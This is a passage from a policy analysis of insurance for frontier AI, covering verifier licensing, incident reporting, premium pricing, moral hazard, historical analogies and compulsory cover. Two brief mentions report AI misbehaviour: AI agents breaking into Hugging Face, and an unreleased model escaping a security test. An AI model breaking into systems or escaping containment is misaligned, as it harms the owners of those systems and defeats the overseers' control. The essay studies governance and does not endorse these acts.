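| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July |
| California | SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards | Failed in that session |
| Connecticut | The state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them | Enacted as a pilot in spring |
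| Virginia | A state commission studies the idea | Directed by the state |

The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

In most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. The shield in SB 813 would have made a lenient verifier even more attractive to developers. A government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Weil points out that this would require technical expertise, and the reason for using private verifiers was that governments lacked it.

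That objection is strong but not decisive. A regulator that can't do the whole audit itself may still be able to notice that one verifier passes everyone, or that its results differ from a second team's. Gujarat's regulator, for example, didn't need to measure every chimney. But this would still require that developers couldn't easily shop around for a verifier, so a law that licensed verifiers would work better if it also assigned them to developers.

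### Incident databases and mandatory reports

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents that combines public reports with private information from policyholders. They also want NIST to run a voluntary database modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before publishing anything. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

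Anonymity would be harder to preserve for frontier developers than for pilots. There are thousands of pilots, so a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any of them, but a report about an unreleased model that escaped a security test could come from only a few companies. Anonymous reporting would suit downstream businesses better. A bank could report that its agent had quoted an old payment deadline without revealing which bank it was.

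Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cyber incidents. That rule requires a listed company to publicly disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A rule for AI would need a similarly clear trigger, because a company might otherwise put off deciding whether an incident was severe, or stop looking for incidents that it would have to report.

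Governments already require some reporting, but mostly to government bodies. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the House of Commons science committee wrote to ask British ministers what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The table shows what information an insurer can get from existing sources.

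| Source | Can an insurer see it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Failures that nobody made public |
| Court filings | Yes, unless sealed | Disputes settled before a lawsuit |
| Developers' risk reports and METR's reviews | Yes, with redactions | Much of the underlying evidence |
| Listed companies' cyber disclosures | Yes | Small incidents, and AI errors that involve no security breach |
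| Incident reports under California's 2025 frontier AI law | No; the state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027 | Names, details and less severe failures |
| Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act | Generally not | Most details, because they go to regulators |
| CyberAcuView | Members only | AI losses outside members' cyber policies |

Confidential reports can help a regulator respond to an emergency, but an insurer can't use them to set a price. If the regulator published everything, companies would word each report to guard against lawsuits. A regulator could instead publish the cause, the model version and the approximate loss after a few months, and give insurers the details sooner under a confidentiality agreement. Models change so quickly that a year's delay would make the report much less useful.

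Insurers couldn't calculate a failure rate even from complete incident reports, because none of these sources consistently records how much people used the system that failed. Developers could report monthly usage for each model version alongside their incidents. This wouldn't reveal how the model works, but it would show competitors how well each version was selling.

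## Whether premiums reveal risk and make developers safer

Some advocates expect that if insurers got the information they need, the benefits would reach well beyond policyholders. Brundage and colleagues argue that premiums would turn scattered opinions about AI risk into "a single, continuously updating number". Policymakers could use it when writing rules, and the public could see whether AI was getting safer. Advocates also expect insurers to push developers to take more care. Either effect could occur without the other. A premium might track a developer's risk closely without making the developer more careful, and an insurer that insisted on good safeguards could make a developer safer even if it priced the risk badly.

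### What else moves a premium

Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover and has a 1 percent chance each year of a loss that uses all of it. The expected annual loss is $5 million. Investors' usual 10 percent return on the $500 million at risk adds $50 million, so the premium is $55 million before expenses. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| What changes | Expected loss | Premium |
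|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | $55 million |
| The developer halves the chance of the loss | $2.5 million | $52.5 million |
| A new exclusion removes half of the expected loss | $2.5 million | $52.5 million |
| Investors accept 5 percent instead of 10 | $5 million | $30 million |
| The insurer offers only half the limit | $2.5 million | $27.5 million |
| A court ruling doubles the chance that the developer has to pay | $10 million | $60 million |
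| A rival insurer sells below cost to win the business | $5 million | Whatever the rival chooses |

The developer becomes safer only in the second row, where its premium falls by less than 5 percent. Cheaper capital cuts the premium by 45 percent without changing the danger. The new exclusion produces the same premium as the safer developer, so anyone who saw only the price could not tell the two apart.

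Insurance prices also move in cycles. In some years insurers compete hard for business and undercharge, then they raise prices after heavy losses or when capital becomes scarce. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the jump in cyber premiums after the ransomware attacks of 2020 and 2021 has since reversed, as has the rise in the share of premiums paid out in claims. Attacks had increased, but premiums rose after the losses, so they would have been a poor early warning.

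Courts in many places, including the United States, take a defendant's insurance into account and tend to award more when the cover is larger. A developer that doubled its coverage limit could therefore face larger awards even if its models stayed the same.

Under current practice, a developer negotiates its policy in private, usually once a year, so its premium would be neither public nor continuously updated. Outsiders don't reliably know how much cover OpenAI holds, let alone what it pays. Investors could trade a catastrophe bond every day, but its price would also change with their appetite for risk.

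Insurers could produce a better measure by publishing the expected loss separately from the cost of capital, for a standard policy with a fixed limit and fixed exclusions. In the table, the expected loss would fall by half when the developer became safer. Comparing developers on the same day would be even more reliable, because changes in the capital market would affect them all. The estimates would still be largely judgments, made by a few insurers that had probably read the same audits.

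Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators collect market-wide figures on the number of AI policies, the premiums paid and the share paid out in claims. Those figures would help regulators follow the growth of the market, but they couldn't tell from a total for thousands of policyholders that one developer had become more dangerous.

### Losses that never reach a premium

A liability insurer pays only when someone can make the policyholder pay. This leaves out harms that have many joint causes and affect each person too little to sue over. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of the disappearance of American newsrooms, to which changes in advertising, business models and social media all contributed. AI might similarly weaken people's skills as they come to rely on it for analysis. Brundage and colleagues also exclude that kind of risk from their audits, so neither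 the audit nor the premium would reflect it.

Harms that take years to appear are also hard to include in a premium. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, and insurers had to pay under policies they had sold long before. Many liability policies now cover only claims made during the policy period. This protects insurers from unexpected claims on old policies, but it also means the premium for 2027 doesn't need to account for an injury discovered in 2040.

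Premiums also leave out losses that insurers won't cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a new model made it much easier to attack a power grid, the developer's premium might not change.

The premium also does not depend on how far a loss exceeds the policy's limit. If the limit is $5 billion, a 1 percent annual chance of $10 billion in harm and a 1 percent annual chance of $1 trillion in harm both have an expected cost to the insurer of $50 million a year.

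### A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes

Insurance can make policyholders less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by charging careless clients more, making clients pay part of each loss, inspecting their work and refusing to cover those without basic safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out a framework for judging when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall.

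In the framework, a firm that judged its risks correctly and paid for all the harm it caused would already have the right incentives, and insurance could only weaken them. Insurers can reduce harm only where firms would be careless without insurance. The standard example is a judgment-proof firm, whose liabilities could exceed everything it owns.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. A safety measure that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. It would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $500 million, so the firm has no financial reason to adopt it.

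Now suppose the firm buys cover with a $5 billion limit, at a fair premium of $50 million. Victims could collect $105 billion instead of $100 billion. If the insurer halved the premium for the safer firm, the measure would be worth $525 million to the firm, still far below its $2 billion cost. The insurer could make the measure a condition of cover, but a firm free to refuse would go without the policy rather than pay for the measure.

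The measure would pay for itself only if the firm bought at least $300 billion of cover at a premium that fully reflected its risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion. All US property and liability insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind.

The same policy could make the firm more careless about smaller accidents. Suppose the firm also has a 10 percent chance each year of a $5 billion accident, which it could cover from its own assets. A precaution that halves this chance costs $200 million and saves the firm $250 million on average, so without insurance the firm takes it. With full cover at a fixed premium, the precaution saves the firm nothing. The incentive returns only if the insurer can check the precaution and reduce the premium from $500 million to $250 million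 in exchange. A large deductible would avoid most of this problem, and Weil would prefer cover that pays only once the developer's own assets run out.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, argues that judgment-proofness, or developers' inability to pay the damages they owe, is not the biggest problem in frontier AI. The paper compares developers' finances in mid-2025 with a $20 billion liability. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid, while several start-ups probably couldn't. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a doubtful case, but it now has $131 billion on hand and could pay.

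The $20 billion figure is Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could cover, so the comparison is a fair test of how much insurance could help, but not of how large the problem is. A $1 trillion loss would still be more than seven times Anthropic's money on hand. Developers therefore still have too little incentive to prevent the very worst disasters, and insurers can't add much by putting more money at stake.

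### Other reasons developers may take too little care

Trout gives more weight to competition. A developer that spends heavily on safety research pays for all of it, while its rivals can copy much of what it learns. It also risks falling behind in the competition for customers. A start-up that is quickly spending its investors' money may see that as a more likely cause of failure than a rare lawsuit. Developers also share a reputation, so one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them, but that company would bear only part of the harm.

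An insurer doesn't mind which client wins as long as none causes a large claim, so it can require the same safeguard from all of them and pay for research that reduces claims across its business. US car insurers did this when they funded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout expects insurers to raise the minimum standard in this way, but sees no reason for them to aim for the best possible safety. Insurers are also unlikely to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their clients' current products.

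Premiums may also counter two other distortions in developers' incentives. Developers may count on a government rescue after a disaster, whereas a premium makes them pay for part of the risk in advance. The expectation of rescue may be weaker than it looks, since a government could shut the industry down instead. The second distortion is that managers may leave before a disaster happens. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year, an executive who stays for five years has about a 95 percent chance of never seeing one. The premium appears in the accounts every year, so even that executive has a reason to reduce it. But underwriters change jobs too, and some may sell cheap policies now and leave the claims to their successors.

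People also tend either to exaggerate very small risks or to treat them as zero, and technology founders are unusually confident. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more experience with rare losses, and regulators check whether insurers could survive them.

These arguments are plausible, but the evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is thin. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future AI systems, and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. Researchers' preferences don't establish that developers spend less on safety than they would in a well-functioning market, or that an insurer would make them spend more.

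### The conditions for success

Trout concludes that insurance could do the most good for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. It could do much less for everyday failures, because customers can already punish those by leaving. A developer that eliminated hallucinations would win business with or without insurance. The bank's policy for its customer service agent is therefore valuable mainly for spreading losses and helping the bank choose a supplier, and any improvement in safety would probably be modest.

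Whether insurers reduce the risk of catastrophes depends partly on what kind of insurer they are and how much they could lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers know their clients' work better than general insurers do, and mutuals, like the one the nuclear utilities formed, have the best record. An insurer with few competitors also has more reason to invest in safety, because a rival is less likely to take a client with a lower price after the insurer has improved that client's safeguards.

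Liability rules can also give an insurer a reason to keep quiet about ways to prevent accidents. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than it should have, and courts often judge this by what other companies do. Suppose every developer tests new models for two weeks, and an insurer that covers them all discovers that four weeks would prevent many accidents. If the insurer shares this and one client starts testing for four weeks, victims can argue that the other developers were negligent, and the insurer may face more claims.

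Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its insurer therefore gains from anything that prevents accidents, and gains less from hiring lawyers to argue that the developer met the usual standard of care. But developers would also pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

The cybersecurity scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price the technology of an individual AI company, and expect them to rely on rough measures such as the company's size and the industries it serves. A charge per conversation gives a developer a reason to sell fewer conversations, but not to make each one safer. Trout accepts this objection in part, but replies that slower deployment could still reduce harm if competition is making developers move too fast, and that insurers can demand particular safeguards without knowing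 exactly what each is worth.

### Cars, pollution and anaesthesia

Advocates often point to technologies that became safer after insurers got involved. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who have all worked for AIUC, give examples in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They cite the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. They also say that the car insurers' safety institute, founded in 1959, contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century.

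Most of that fall came too early for the institute to have caused it. Deaths on American roads fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about five by 1960. The institute may well have saved lives afterwards, but so did better roads, seat belts, medical care and government rules.

A study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman comes closer to separating cause from coincidence. It looked at US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would have overstated the effect of monitoring. But they also became 30 percent safer once the monitoring began. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, however, found strong evidence that wider insurance made drivers less careful.

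The results for pollution insurance are similarly mixed, in a way that fits Trout's framework. Insurance seems to have made companies more careful about oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it sometimes seems to have made them more careless about small, frequent releases.

The usual success story from medicine is the Closed Claims Project of the American Society of Anesthesiologists. Since the mid-1980s, anaesthetists have collected malpractice claims that insurers had finished handling and studied each file to find out what went wrong. No single hospital had enough serious accidents for its staff to see the patterns. Trout and colleagues credit the project with turning these claims into best practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get.

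The project is good evidence that pooled claims can reveal how accidents happen, but weaker evidence that the pooling caused the fall in deaths, because drugs, equipment and training were improving at the same time. The society adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1986, before the project had published most of its findings. Frederick Cheney and others who worked on the project examined 6,894 of its claims. In 2006 they reported that the share involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen since 1975, and that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors.

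Even that trend describes only claims. The files leave out injuries that never led to a claim and the many operations that went well, so they can't provide a death rate. A similar project for AI could find, for example, that outdated documents keep causing wrong answers, but it would need usage data to show that agents had become safer. Anaesthetists led the work using files that insurers supplied, so insurers that followed this example would have to let outside engineers read their AI claims.

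### Whether cyber insurers improved security

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, and scholars who have studied it doubt that insurers did much for security. Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that insurers' growing use of data and technology had changed their behaviour very little, and called its effect largely symbolic. Schwarcz and Wolff write that after a breach, insurers help to pay for lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. This can reduce what the client owes, but it also makes it harder for anyone to learn from the breach.

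The insurers' own results look better. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. Results differed widely between companies. Between 2015 and 2017, about one in twenty of the specialists that write the largest and most complex policies paid out more than it collected. If some insurers consistently pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims than others, they might be better at preventing attacks.

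A low loss ratio can also have nothing to do with prevention. If two insurers each paid $10 million in claims for the same number of similar attacks, but one charged $15 million in premiums and the other $30 million, their loss ratios would be 67 and 33 percent. Other insurers might have low ratios because they chose safer clients, excluded the most expensive attacks or had a lucky year. Trout takes the cyber figures as evidence that insurers price the whole market reasonably well, but acknowledges that the figures reveal little about how well insurers price each client.

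The same caution applies to conditions of cover. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, and companies that use it may have fewer breaches. But those companies may also install updates faster and train their staff better, and some would have adopted multi-factor authentication even if insurers had not required it.

An AI insurer could use its clients' renewal dates to test whether its conditions work. Suppose it requires each client to add a human check on payments when its policy next renews. Clients that renew in January would adopt the check eleven months before those that renew in December, and renewal dates have little to do with how careful a company is. With 50 clients like the bank in each group, the insurer would normally expect about 92 claims from each group over those months. If the January group had only 46, the check would probably be why. The insurer would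 also have to track the January clients that left instead of complying, because otherwise it would be comparing the most cooperative companies with everyone else.

### Compulsory or voluntary cover

The best argument for compulsory insurance is that the developers who most need it have the least reason to buy it. A judgment-proof firm gains little from insuring against a loss it could never pay, and an overconfident one doesn't believe the loss will happen. The people they might harm have no say in whether they insure. Developers also have much more reason to meet an insurer's conditions if they can't operate without a policy. If insurance were compulsory, the firm in the earlier example couldn't avoid the $2 billion safety measure by going uninsured.

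Some evidence suggests that requiring insurance works. Texas made oil and gas producers buy bonds, a form of insurance, to cover the cost of cleaning up their wells. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, and that environmental results improved sharply. But part of the improvement came from driving out the worst firms. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a government might be unwilling to let a insurance requirement drive the worst ones out.

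The best argument for voluntary cover is that insurers may be unwilling to sell what a mandate would require. Trout's proposal for compulsory catastrophe insurance calls for limits of $2 billion or more. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and he expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. A mandate could then accidentally ban frontier AI, or the government might have to accept policies that cover little. Insurers would also gain a veto over which companies may develop AI, based on probabilities they can't estimate well.

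Voluntary arrangements have already worked for some losses. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to cover infringement claims against its customers, and other developers made similar promises within months because customers could compare contracts. But competition for customers does little to protect third parties harmed by a model, because they have no contract with the developer.

A mandate could also make things worse if it covered the wrong risks. Trout warns against requiring many developers and downstream businesses to carry about $100 million of cover each for a wide range of losses. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and would learn to price the rest only after claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Existing policies and new AI products already cover many of the smaller losses, so this kind of mandate would mostly add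 paperwork.

The case for compulsory insurance is therefore limited to catastrophes, and it holds only if governments arrange a supply of cover at the same time. If developers didn't form the mutual that Trout proposes, governments could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which governments sometimes authorise for risks that the ordinary market won't cover. Developers might prefer the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members.

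Price alone would probably have little influence on the largest developers even then. At 6 to 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer that went from being the worst risk to the best would save $80 million a year, or one ten-thousandth of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing. For a small developer, the same premium could exceed its revenue, which is why Trout suggests that the required limit could rise with a company's activity. The insurer would have to influence the largest companies through its conditions, such as a minimum level of audit before each release, and through its right to refuse cover.

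If compulsory cover required every developer to buy the same policy, outsiders could compare developers' premiums without adjusting for different limits and exclusions. But Trout wants a single insurer, so there would be no competitor's estimates to compare with its own.
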